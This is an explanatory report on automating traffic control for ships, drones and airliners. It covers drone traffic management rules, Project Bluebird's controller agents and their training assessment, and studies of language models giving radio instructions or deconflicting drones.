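Each ship carries its own officers to avoid collisions, so the number of people keeping watch grows with the traffic. If the number of ships in an area rises from 20 to 30, the number of possible pairs of ships more than doubles, but each officer on watch has 29 other ships to track instead of 19, an increase of about half. The officer's load may rise faster in a crowded strait, where a turn to avoid one ship can create a problem with another. A VTS operator's position is closer to an air traffic controller's, because the operator monitors traffic across the whole area. With 100 ships there are 4,950 pairs, and 10% more ships would add over 1,000.

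Trade can also grow faster than traffic because larger ships carry more cargo per voyage. UN Trade and Development estimates that seaborne trade reached about 12.7 billion tonnes in 2024, up 2.2% from the year before. The world fleet has roughly 110,000 ships of at least 100 gross tonnage. The largest container ships can each carry as much as three ships of 8,000 containers, which means fewer encounters at sea. But they also deliver their cargo all at once and need deeper channels and more room to turn.

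Port congestion often has little to do with navigation. In the winter of 2021–22, more than 100 container ships were waiting to unload at Los Angeles and Long Beach. The ports were short of space, and trucks and warehouses could not clear containers fast enough. Better arrival schedules could have saved fuel, but removing the ships' crews would not have shortened the wait.

The stronger case for automation at sea is the supply and cost of officers. In 2021, the shipowners' associations BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping estimated that the world was about 26,000 certified officers short, or roughly 3% of the number it needed. They expected the industry to need nearly 90,000 more by 2026. Employers benefit from a large supply of recruits, so their estimate deserves some caution. Better pay, shorter contracts and more training places could also reduce a shortage of this size. Software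 that let ships sail with fewer officers would ease the shortage even if traffic never grew.

### Who wants automation, and how much?

Airlines have a strong financial reason to want automation. En route control charges in Europe came to €11.8 billion in 2025, €3.9 billion more than in 2019 for almost the same number of flights. The average charge per flight rose from about €710 to €1,060, partly because of inflation. A study reported in AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* put the cost of control delays to airlines and passengers at €16.1 billion from 2015 to October 2025, or about €1.5 billion a year. On these figures, airlines could gain more from cheaper control than from fewer delays, so the pressure to automate would continue even if every centre were fully staffed.

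European planners go furthest, with a roadmap for software to act alone in certain phases of flight by 2045. Staff representatives have not rejected automation outright. In comments published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Gauthier Sturtzer of the European Transport Workers' Federation called professional staff "part of the solution" and said changes to the airspace must address how automation affects them.

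American officials present AI as a way to help controllers, not replace them. The FAA's plan combines new software with more hiring, and the FAA (2026) describes AI in its announcement as a way to simulate and manage traffic before the day of departure. This does not necessarily contradict the European position, since the American staffing plan ends in 2028 and includes little about how controllers might work in 2045.

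NATCA also welcomes new technology. Michigan Public's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026) reports that the union's president, Nick Daniels, called it a "force multiplier" and said it would not compete with controllers for jobs. Daniels wants it to take over routine work so that controllers can concentrate on critical tasks, which fits Welch's finding that routine tasks take up the most time. Supporting such technology is easy during a shortage, when a tool that lets each controller handle more aircraft puts nobody out of work. Once the vacancies were filled, the same tool would reduce the number of controllers needed unless traffic grew enough to offset the gain.

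Seafarers have been more worried than controllers. In a 2018 survey of nearly 900 maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, more than 80% considered automation a threat to jobs, and a similar share thought unmanned ships would threaten safety at sea. Yet most also thought automation could make shipping safer. Controllers expect to keep their jobs and get better tools, whereas a crewless ship eliminates the jobs on board.

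## How is drone traffic managed without controllers?

Planners left controllers out of drone traffic from the start, so small drones don't threaten controllers' jobs. In drone traffic management, called UTM in the United States and U-space in Europe, operators' computers exchange flight plans before take-off. Software compares the plans and automatically accepts or refuses each one.

Most small drones fly below 400 feet, largely in airspace where controllers don't keep aircraft apart. Pilots of light aircraft and helicopters there watch for one another. US rules normally require a drone's operator to keep it in sight and watch for other aircraft from the ground, but the operator can't do this when the drone flies several miles away to deliver a parcel.

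Extending air traffic control to low-flying drones would be slow and expensive. A controller would have to contact each drone's remote pilot, even for flights lasting only a few minutes. The charges that airlines pay for control would also be far too high for a drone delivering one meal.

### How much traffic there is

The United States had 424,516 active commercial drones at the end of 2025, and the FAA expects the fleet to grow about 5% a year, to 540,845 by 2030. The recreational fleet, roughly 1.6 million drones, is shrinking for now. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, quotes an earlier FAA forecast of more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025. That is close to the number ever registered, whereas the FAA's new figure covers only current registrations. The earlier forecast had the fleet growing at a similar rate, about 4% a year,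 to 1.18 million by 2029, so the two differ mainly in what they count. The commercial fleet grew by almost 2,000 drones a month in 2025, down from about 3,200 in 2024, mainly because operators registered fewer new ones.

The number of flights matters more than fleet size, but drone operators don't have to report their flights. In an FAA survey, licensed operators who did any commercial or public work averaged 206 such flights in 2025, each lasting about 24 minutes.

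Air taxis are electric aircraft for short passenger trips, and most take off vertically. The FAA forecasts 24,600 trips in the first full year of service, including airport shuttles, commuter flights, cargo and hospital transfers. By the sixth year it expects 1.6 million trips, or about 4,400 a day, flown by 367 aircraft in 32 metropolitan areas. That averages fewer than 140 flights a day in each area. The forecast gives no date for the first year, although several manufacturers plan to start service in 2026 or 2027.

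### From flight plan to landing

The operator's software divides the planned route into volumes, each a block of airspace with a start time and an end time, and sends them to a service provider. The provider uses a shared index to find nearby plans (Jessen, 2025, *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*). It then compares the new volumes with those already accepted. Two volumes conflict only if they overlap in area, altitude and time.

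Suppose two delivery drones fly at 60 miles an hour on routes that cross. Each drone's provider reserves the mile of route centred on the crossing for the minute it takes to fly, plus 30 seconds before and after in case the drone is early or late.

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | East | North |
| Take-off | 12:00:00 | 12:01:15 |
| Reaches the crossing | 12:02:00 | 12:02:15 |
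| Altitude reserved | 200–250 feet | 200–250 feet |
| Time reserved | 12:01:00–12:03:00 | 12:01:15–12:03:15 |

The drones would pass about 930 feet apart if both kept exactly to schedule, but they could collide if flight A ran 15 seconds late. Flight A filed first and has already reserved its volume of airspace, so flight B's provider refuses the overlapping plan. Operator B can delay take-off until 12:03:00, or leave on time and fly between 260 and 310 feet.

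This method is simple but uses a lot of airspace. Each flight reserves the crossing for two minutes, although the drone passes through it almost instantly, so the crossing can take at most 30 flights an hour at that altitude. Reserving only a quarter of a mile would cut the time to 75 seconds and raise the limit to 48 flights. Most of those 75 seconds allow for drones arriving early or late, so raising the limit much further would require drones to keep to their schedules more precisely.

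In flight, the provider checks that the drone stays within its volumes (conformance monitoring). If a headwind delays the drone, the operator needs a new plan. In the case Jessen simulated, if no new plan is accepted within 60 seconds, the operator declares a contingency and may have to end the flight early.

Drone planners use the same three layers as ICAO: planning, separation in flight and last-moment avoidance. Separation in flight is the least developed. According to *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026), current designs don't specify which radio channel drones should use to coordinate with each other in the air, what format their messages should take or how recent those messages must be. Drones therefore have to rely more on planning and on-board detection than airliners do.

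### When everyone replans at once

Jessen, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested the exchange of plans during a sudden disruption. In the simulation, an authority closes some airspace, perhaps for an official visit, and 40 planned flights handled by two providers need new routes. At the same time, a drone already in the air falls behind schedule and also needs a new plan.

The providers slow each other down because each must show that it checked its plan against the latest information about the airspace. If another provider gets a nearby plan accepted during the check, the check starts again, up to five times. When the 40 operators submitted their new plans within 30 seconds, the slowest 5% of checks took nearly 30 seconds or more. That would use up about half of the airborne drone's 60 seconds, not counting the time needed to calculate the route and send it to the drone.

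A human controller would deal first with aircraft already in the air, but the simulated scheme served whoever finished first, which also raised a question of fairness. One flight always lost its place to a rival when both providers had good connections, but it was accepted more often as the rival's connection got slower. A company could therefore gain access to airspace by moving its servers closer to the index.

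These results come from one invented scenario, and the software only accepted or refused plans and did not look for other routes. A rule giving priority to drones in flight might remove much of the danger, and Jessen proposes to test such changes. The delay is still a useful warning, because 40 flights is a small number for a city with regular deliveries.

### The trial around Dallas

In 2024 the FAA first allowed two companies, Zipline and Wing, to fly deliveries beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace using UTM. The companies manage the traffic under FAA oversight. The FAA's *Listening Session Industry* describes a trial limited to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet, in which every participant has agreed to share data. By January 2026 the trial included 17 service providers and operators, according to Flytrex, a delivery company quoted by DroneLife (2026).

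Unmanned Airspace reports that in June 2026 Flytrex and Wing announced that the system was separating thousands of flights a month with no airspace conflicts. This shows that competing companies can run a shared planning system every day, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Software that refuses overlapping plans should leave few overlaps, and even 9,000 flights a month would mean only 300 a day across a very large metropolitan area, where most drones would never have come near each other anyway. A better measure would be how often drones left their planned volumes and how close they came to other aircraft, including helicopters that weren't sharing plans.

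The FAA is more confident. According to GAO, the agency says it learned from the trial that the industry can effectively govern many aspects of such a system itself.

### Aircraft that don't share their plans

A drone has to detect crewed aircraft by other means. The most common is ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position at least once a second. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and most relied on receiving ADS-B. Drones generally may not transmit it, partly because so many of them could overload the frequency. A helicopter pilot therefore cannot see them on an ADS-B display.

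Gliders, crop dusters and some police and military flights don't broadcast either, and hills can block the signal at low altitude. GAO's interviewees said that cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up traffic noise, and ground radar may have a short range and is hard to move. Private pilots' groups want drones to carry a second sensor as well as ADS-B, but one drone company objected that a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. Some drones steer away automatically after detecting an aircraft, while others need a person to steer them.

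In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace waivers with a general rule, known as Part 108. Under the proposal, approved data providers could keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft, and an operator could act as its own provider, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* adds that providers would need an FAA certificate and separate authorisation for each service. But not every operation would have to use a provider, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* by AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association. Some drones could therefore fly without taking part in the exchange of plans.

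The most disputed part concerns who gives way. At present small drones must yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft would have to yield to a drone unless at least one of these exceptions applied, as FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) sets out:

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
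- it is in the controlled airspace around a busy airport
- it is over one of the most densely populated areas

More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed this change. Many objected that rules that varied by location would confuse pilots, and that crewed aircraft could not give way in practice. The second objection is hard to answer because a glider pilot has little chance of seeing a small drone in time, and a drone that relies on ADS-B cannot detect a glider that has no transmitter. The change would settle who was at fault after a collision without giving either side a new way to prevent one. The FAA itself had told GAO that a similar idea from an earlier committee did not account for how hard it would be for some aircraft to give way.

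Putting a transmitter on every low-flying aircraft would help much more, and many commenters supported it. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but was concerned about the cost. It hopes pilots will buy cheap portable beacons to keep their right of way. In tests in 2024, a portable device's signal weakened depending on where it sat in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days to ask which devices were available.

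The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, and had been under White House review since 10 July (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Meanwhile, the FAA still approves flights case by case. In November it used a waiver to let a company fly a drone from Louisiana to an oil platform (RTTNews, *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America*, 2026).

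### Europe's U-space

Under a 2021 European Union regulation, countries designate areas as U-space. Certified companies provide services there, including identifying drones, warning operators of restricted airspace, authorising flights and supplying information about other traffic.

Progress has been slow in Europe too. On 25 November 2026, Italy's aviation authority announced that it had certified STRADAai to provide these four services, making it only the fourth certified provider in Europe, according to LSDI's *Droni, ENAC certifica STRADAai per i servizi U-Space*. The certificate is valid throughout the EU but does not open any new U-space area. Spain has made ENAIRE, its national air traffic control company, the single source of common information for U-space, according to SkyGrid's (2026) announcement of its partnership with ENAIRE. In Dallas, by contrast, the companies run the network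 of services among themselves.

### Can a language model keep drones apart?

Researchers are also trying to automate the missing middle layer. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested whether a language model could keep drones apart in a simulation of the airspace over Frisco, Texas. Each drone followed a fixed route and could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed.

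The team first wrote if–then rules for choosing among the three actions. It ran these in the simulator, recorded more than 38,000 situations and the action the rules chose in each, and turned the records into text. It then trained Qwen-Math-7B, a small language model, in two ways. Supervised tuning taught the model to copy the rules' choices. With GRPO, the model produced four answers to each situation, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four.

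The researchers then ran three new traffic layouts ten times each. The model controlled 10 drones in every run, and the original rules controlled the rest.

| Model | Matched the rules' choice on new situations | Model's drones with no near collision | Near collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 27% | 5–20% | 3.4–4.0 |
| Supervised tuning | 88% | 52–77% | 1.0–1.9 |
| GRPO | 53% | 27–57% | 1.7–3.0 |

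Training helped a great deal, but between about a quarter and a half of the drones controlled by the best model still had a near collision. Even a model that matches the rules 88% of the time is likely to make mistakes over a whole flight, because a drone makes many choices. If each choice were independent, the chance of getting five in a row right would be only 53%. Many wrong choices are harmless, but a single one at a merging point may be dangerous.

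Sharifi and colleagues did not report the most important comparison, a run in which the rules controlled every drone. Without it, nobody can tell whether the near collisions came from the model, the rules or traffic too dense for speed changes alone to prevent them. In two of the three layouts, more than half of the near collisions under supervised tuning involved a drone that was following the rules. GRPO's lower scores are also weak evidence about learning from experience in general, because it was rewarded for agreeing with the rules rather than for keeping the drones apart.

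A larger language model might choose better, but its speed would be a problem. Even this small one took about 0.2 seconds per drone, and the total time grew in proportion to the number of drones. Thirty drones sharing one computer would take 6 seconds, during which a drone flying at 60 miles an hour covers about 530 feet. The if–then rules need far less computing, so a language model would have to be clearly safer to be worth using. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet replace established methods.

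### What would carry over to airliners

Much of the planning system for drones could also work for airliners. Airlines already file flight plans, and computers already assign their departure slots. Providers could compare airliners' planned paths in the same way and check that each aircraft kept to its own.

Reserving whole volumes of airspace before departure would work badly for airliners. A European departure slot has a 15-minute take-off window, so each volume would have to be reserved for at least 15 minutes, in which time an airliner at 480 knots flies 120 nautical miles. Controllers can keep two airliners only 5 miles apart because they watch the aircraft and correct their paths in flight. Reservations suit drones better because a short flight leaves less time for errors to build up, and a two-minute reservation wastes little airspace when the sky is nearly empty.

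Airliners therefore depend most on separation in flight, the layer least developed in drone systems. Success in Dallas provides little evidence about whether software can do that part of a controller's job.

Failures are also usually less serious for drones than for airliners. A drone that loses its plan can often land or turn back and deliver its parcel late, although it can still injure people on the ground or hit a helicopter. An airliner cannot stop in the air and may be far from a runway. Drone companies can therefore learn from small failures in regular service, which would be unacceptable with passengers on board.

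One advantage for airliners is that nearly every aircraft at cruising altitude files a flight plan and carries a transponder, so traffic software there would have far fewer unknown aircraft to deal with than a drone does at 300 feet.

The system's first test with passengers will probably be air taxis. Jessen says the network proposed for them largely copies UTM. Their short, repeated routes also suit reserved volumes of airspace. But the FAA expects airport shuttles to be the largest group of these flights, and they will end in airspace where controllers already separate airliners.

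## Can software do the air traffic controller's job?

Software cannot yet do the whole job. Several research programs can keep simulated airliners apart. In August 2025, British assessors graded one of them on exercises from the first course that trainee controllers take, and judged it satisfactory in three of four skills but failed it on safety. In daily service, people still choose the instructions that keep airliners apart, and KUNR reported that the FAA's SMART also leaves that work to them.

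Much of the recent evidence comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace. Its researchers have built several competing programs, called agents, and a detailed computer model of British airspace to test them in. The agents differ mainly in how they choose instructions for aircraft.

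### Rules, with a simulation to check them

The oldest method is to write rules for what a controller would do. Researchers have built rule-based programs since the 1970s, and Heinz Erzberger's work at NASA on automated conflict resolution, published in 2006, is one example. These programs identify the type of conflict, look up the manoeuvres that suit it and choose the first one that seems to work. Controllers can follow the reasoning, but a standard manoeuvre may resolve a conflict between two aircraft and put one of them in the path of a third.

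Agent Mallard, one of the Bluebird programs, therefore simulates each candidate instruction before issuing it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats every few seconds. The software plans the most efficient path for each aircraft, then simulates the next hour of traffic several times, with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute radio failure. If two aircraft come too close in any of these runs, it looks for a remedy.

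Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, both at 35,000 feet and 480 knots. A is 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 44. The closest-approach formula that ships use shows that they will pass 2.8 miles apart in a little over five minutes, when the minimum is 5 miles. Mallard sorts conflicts into 36 classes by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. This one is level, crossing and at similar speeds. If a third aircraft, C, is flying west nearby at 34,000 feet, the search might go like this:

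1. The first strategy on Mallard's general list is a sideways move for aircraft meeting head-on, so the software skips it.
2. The second is a descent. The software writes a descent to 34,000 feet into A's plan and simulates the whole sector again. A now comes too close to C, so it removes the descent.
3. The third is a climb. With A at 36,000 feet, the simulation finds no conflict, even if the radio fails after the instruction.
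4. The software accepts this plan without looking for a better one and tells A to climb.

When every remedy creates another conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too, but stops after three changes in a row. With six strategies for each conflict, it might have to simulate 258 revised plans. If none works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

Mallard keeps the search this small by assuming that aircraft follow fixed lanes by satellite navigation. If the lanes are 7 miles apart and each aircraft stays within a mile of its lane's centre, aircraft in neighbouring lanes are always at least 5 miles apart. Much of today's airspace has no such lanes. British controllers who reviewed example scenarios found Mallard's reasoning familiar, but it has so far run only a few of the simpler training exercises.

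### Optimising whole paths

Falcon, another Bluebird agent, is an optimiser that adjusts entire flight paths instead of choosing from a list of manoeuvres. It represents each path as a series of points with an altitude at each. It generates many variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and uses the best to produce the next batch. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that every path must also leave the sector under the conditions agreed with the next sector.

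In the crossing conflict, an optimiser might turn A just 5 degrees left, widening the gap to 5.4 miles. This uses very little extra fuel, but a small error in the forecast wind could use up the spare 0.4 miles. Designers can add a larger margin, but it is harder to express a controller's preference for tidy, repeatable manoeuvres in a formula. Kent and colleagues point out that optimised paths often look erratic to controllers and are awkward to put into a radio instruction. The calculation can also take too long in a crowded sector.

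### Learning from penalties

In reinforcement learning, software learns which manoeuvres to use by trying actions in a simulator, receiving rewards and penalties, and gradually favouring the actions that score best. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained this way to steer two aircraft at the same altitude. Every six seconds, the network could turn one of them 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. If it ordered several identical turns at once, another program combined them into one instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees".

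With its weight included, the safety penalty at each step was

penalty = 2 × (1 − d/150) × e^(−(m/5)²)

Here d is the present distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, up to 150, and m is how close they will come if nobody gives another instruction. The penalty grows as the aircraft get nearer and as the predicted gap shrinks. In the crossing conflict, A and B are 59 miles apart, and the choices score as follows:

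| Action | Predicted closest distance | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 miles | 0.88 |
| Turn A or B 10 degrees left | 8.0 miles | 0.09 |
| Turn A or B 10 degrees right | 2.4 miles | 0.97 |

Each instruction carries its own penalty of up to 0.3 a step, which fades over a minute, so a left turn is clearly worthwhile. A third penalty grows as an aircraft leaves its route. If A turned left, it would be 7 miles off course after five minutes and the penalty would be about 0.7 a step, so turning it back once B has passed would lower the total. Training on millions of steps has shaped the network to choose actions that keep the total low without calculating these penalties in use, so people can't read off the reasons for its choices as they can with Mallard.

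In 100 test runs, the aircraft came within 5 miles of each other once. A network that could directly order turns of up to 90 degrees did worse, with nine losses of separation. One failure in 100 is far too many for real traffic, and these runs had only two aircraft. The better network also issued an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run. At the same rate per aircraft, a controller handling 16 aircraft would have to give an instruction every 2.8 seconds, which is less time than most instructions take to say.

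Many earlier studies made the task even easier by allowing only turns or only changes of speed. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, almost eliminated near collisions in simulation with speed changes alone, but their method is for air taxis that can slow to a hover. An airliner can vary its cruising speed only a little.

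### The Project Bluebird assessment

The best evidence about the job as a whole comes from putting agents through part of a real controller's training. Recruits at NATS take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues recreated these exercises for agents to practise on. They then assessed the agents on three further exercises, each 30 minutes long, which they had kept hidden.

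Instructors watched each run, wrote a report and graded every skill on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass. The team tested Falcon and Hawk in January 2025 and a revised Hawk in August. Hawk is a rule-based agent built from training materials and interviews with controllers. The table shows which skills the assessor judged satisfactory.

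| Agent and test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coordination here mostly means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed altitude. Falcon did this perfectly because its designers had made it a fixed requirement. In January, Hawk missed the agreed altitude three times, once by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor also found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft left the sector at the agreed altitude.

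This is real progress in seven months, though the August exercises appear to have been the same three used in January. The agent could not practise on them, but its developers had read detailed comments on how it had failed them. Testing the agent on new exercises would better show how much of the improvement carries over to other situations.

The grades look reasonably reliable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by software. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed as closely about the software as about the trainees. The instructors work for a partner in the project, which might have made them generous, but they failed both agents.

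The assessment covered less than a trainee has to do. The agents sent text commands to the simulator, so nobody graded them on speaking to pilots, catching a misheard readback or fitting calls onto a busy frequency. They didn't have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors either, because the exercises fixed the handover conditions in advance. The assessment also left out the "human factors" part of the course, which includes how a trainee recovers from mistakes. The basic course is only the first stage of a controller's training.

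### Why Hawk failed on safety

Commenting on safety, the assessor noted that Hawk kept aircraft far enough apart throughout, but also listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to "ensure" separation. Falcon also had no losses of separation, and it failed for the same kind of reason.

Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that will stay safe even if they can't speak to the pilot again. Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 30,000 to 36,000 feet, and another will cross its path at 34,000. A program predicts that the first aircraft will be well above the second by the time they meet, so it clears the whole climb. But if the first aircraft is heavier than expected and climbs slowly, it may reach 34,000 feet just as the other arrives. A trained controller would clear it to 33,000 feet, wait until the two had passed, and then clear the rest of the climb. Both methods keep the aircraft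 apart in good conditions, but only the controller's is safe if the radio fails.

This rule still makes sense for software, though regulators might one day relax it for aircraft with a reliable data link. A person watching 16 aircraft may not notice a slow climb in time, whereas a computer can check every aircraft at every radar update and send a correction at once, so software might be able to use tighter plans safely. But a correction only works if it reaches the pilots and they act on it, and radios fail and crews respond late whoever is in control. A plan that depends on a second instruction also becomes dangerous if the software stops.

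The absence of any loss of separation is weak evidence that the software is safe, because the three exercises lasted only 90 minutes in total. Software that lost separation once an hour on average would be disastrous in service, but it would still have a 22% chance of completing the exercises without a loss. Instructors can learn more from how an agent handles each conflict than from counting failures in so short a test.

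### Language models on the radio

Sharifi and colleagues describe two ways language models could help with conflicts. In some studies, conventional software finds the solutions and the model only filters or ranks them to suit the controller's stated preferences. If the software had found both a climb and a turn for aircraft A, the model might choose the turn for a controller who wanted to keep 36,000 feet free. The choice could be poor but would still be safe, as long as the software had checked both options. In other studies, the model gives commands to simulated aircraft, and those commands could be unsafe unless another program checks them.

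In an August 2026 study, *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues tested whether models could handle the controller's side of a radio conversation. They transcribed the radio traffic from one sightseeing flight by a small Cessna around San Francisco Bay. They then gave the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time to nine models, which had to reply as the controller. They varied the written instructions, whether the model saw an example from another flight, and whether the conversation so far contained the model's own replies or the real controller's. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 540 conversations.

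Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for handling call signs and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness (giving the right instruction). Even the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. The sample contained the replies most similar to the real controller's, so a random sample would probably have scored lower.

A human expert who regraded 180 replies scored them about a point higher than GPT-5.5 had, giving 3.79 for correctness instead of 2.89. The expert could see the model's grades, which may have brought the two sets closer together. Correctness received the lowest score in both. Incorrect instructions are hard to catch because a pilot has little reason to question them when they are fluent and correctly phrased.

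Some failures built up over the conversation. Under the longest and strictest set of instructions, models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each such reply stayed in the conversation and made the next one more likely. In one case, a model failed to end the radar service and hand the flight to the next controller, but did both correctly when given the real controller's earlier replies instead of its own. However, when the real replies mentioned winds and pressure settings, models added made-up values of their own.

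The scores probably understate what a language model could do with proper equipment. The models had no radar picture, live weather or information about other traffic, and a human controller without these would also get many instructions wrong. Developers have since released considerably stronger models. In other respects the test was easy. The pilot's lines were fixed, so a bad instruction never led to confusion or an argument, and there was only one flight, in good conditions. The task also had little to do with separating airliners. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should stay out of the control loop but could draft routine messages or help in training.

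### What is close to service?

ARGOS is probably the system closest to use. EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which controls high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, is developing ARGOS as its next control system. The centre's present tools only detect conflicts. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says the new system will also propose the best solutions and might carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

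The centre plans for ARGOS to take over simple situations completely, and later harder ones, while controllers handle the rest with advice from the software. It deliberately chose this over automating a little more of everything each year. Hendrickx argues in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a set of slides for the FAA, that gradual automation inevitably leads to a stage where software makes most decisions and people merely monitor it. The plan depends on the software sorting simple traffic from complex traffic correctly, because a situation that looks simple may stop being simple when one pilot asks to avoid a storm.

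ARGOS requires more separation the further ahead it predicts, from 5 miles now to 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. If the figure rises steadily in between, the aircraft in the crossing conflict would need to be about 7.2 miles apart. The 10-degree left turn would meet this requirement, but the optimiser's 5-degree turn would not. After sending a clearance by data link, ARGOS is meant to check that the crew has selected the altitude it sent.

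Hendrickx presented ARGOS as a prototype in 2023. In 2026, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote that it was still not in operation and that no system anywhere automated the controller's decisions. Their description of ARGOS relies on a 2023 factsheet, so it may have advanced since then.

Germany's aerospace centre (DLR) has tested a similar division of work in simulation, with its digital controller, DIRC, handling some tasks and a person handling the others. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that the two together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's official maximum. A gain of that size without extra staff would be valuable, because splitting sectors takes many more controllers. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and that the aim is to let one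 person run a sector. Neither account gives the number of runs or the errors made, so it is hard to judge how safe the extra traffic was.

Project Bluebird planned a trial on live data in 2026. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that an agent would receive the same information as the controllers at Swanwick, in southern England, and control simulated copies of their aircraft, but its instructions would not be sent to the real aircraft. In an earlier trial, an agent had controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results of that earlier trial "promising" but gave no figures.

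According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the link to live data was still only planned in January 2026. The partners do not appear to have published any results from a live-data trial since. Even a successful trial would have limits, because once the agent gives a different instruction from the human controller, the real aircraft's flight no longer shows what would have happened under the agent's instruction, and the model has to predict it. NATS (2026) announced that the model had already been put to practical use in autumn 2025, to assess applicants for controller training.

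The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller would take a very long time to regulate and bring into service, and that the project's researchers were unlikely to automate the entire task perfectly. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes agents that might advise controllers in the nearer term.

### An aircraft unsure of its landing gear

The aerospace engineer who led the National Academies staffing study doubts that software can replace controllers, arguing that technology can perform only the functions its designers planned for. The engineer's article for CNN gives the example of a small aircraft whose cockpit indicators cannot confirm that its wheels are down. The controller asks the pilot to fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels, tells the pilot they seem to be down and has the fire trucks stand by. The engineer also argues that controllers contribute most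 to safety when conditions are worst.

The evidence supports this for current programs. Mallard can only choose manoeuvres from its list, and its designers would return control to people in severe weather or after a system failure. The objectives for the Bluebird agents do not include handling an emergency, so an agent could pass the whole assessment without being tested on a situation like the one in the engineer's example.

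However, the example combines several tasks, and some are much harder for software than others. Keeping other traffic away from the low pass is ordinary separation. Understanding the pilot's problem and thinking of a low pass are harder, but the argument about these tasks has weakened since the article appeared around the start of 2024, because a language model can respond to requests that nobody listed in advance. Its responses may not be reliable, though. Some of the models in the San Francisco study made up wind readings, and a model that reported the wheels down without seeing them would be worse than no help.

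Other emergencies are mainly traffic problems, and software may handle these better than people. If an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the crew may have to descend to 10,000 feet at once. At 6,000 feet a minute, the descent takes about four minutes and crosses two dozen levels that other aircraft may be using. A program that simulates the whole sector every few seconds could find new paths for all the affected aircraft before a controller had finished instructing the second pilot. This advantage is still theoretical, since none of these studies tested it.

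The objection is therefore strong against removing every controller but weaker against letting software separate routine flights while a person handles the unusual ones. With that arrangement, someone or something must notice when a flight becomes unusual. Mallard alerts a controller when it cannot solve a conflict, but an aircraft with possibly faulty landing gear may not be in conflict with anything. Its path would look normal in every simulation, and the only sign of trouble would be the pilot's radio report.

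## Can ships avoid collisions without a crew?

Software already steers a few cargo ships and a passenger ferry around other traffic on regular routes, but their crews stay on board and can take over. The Norwegian vessel Reach Remote 1 operates with nobody aboard, but people control it from shore. An autonomous ship has a harder task in one respect than the air traffic programs, because they can give instructions to every aircraft in their sector, while the ship controls only itself and has to respond to whatever other vessels do.

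### From sensor to rudder

The ship first has to detect what is around it, usually by combining radar, AIS and cameras into one set of tracks. It then has to classify each track, because the COLREGs give different vessels different duties. For example, a cargo ship in open water must keep clear of a boat that is fishing with nets. In narrow coastal channels it is often impossible to tell whether a small boat is fishing, and wooden boats return weak radar echoes.

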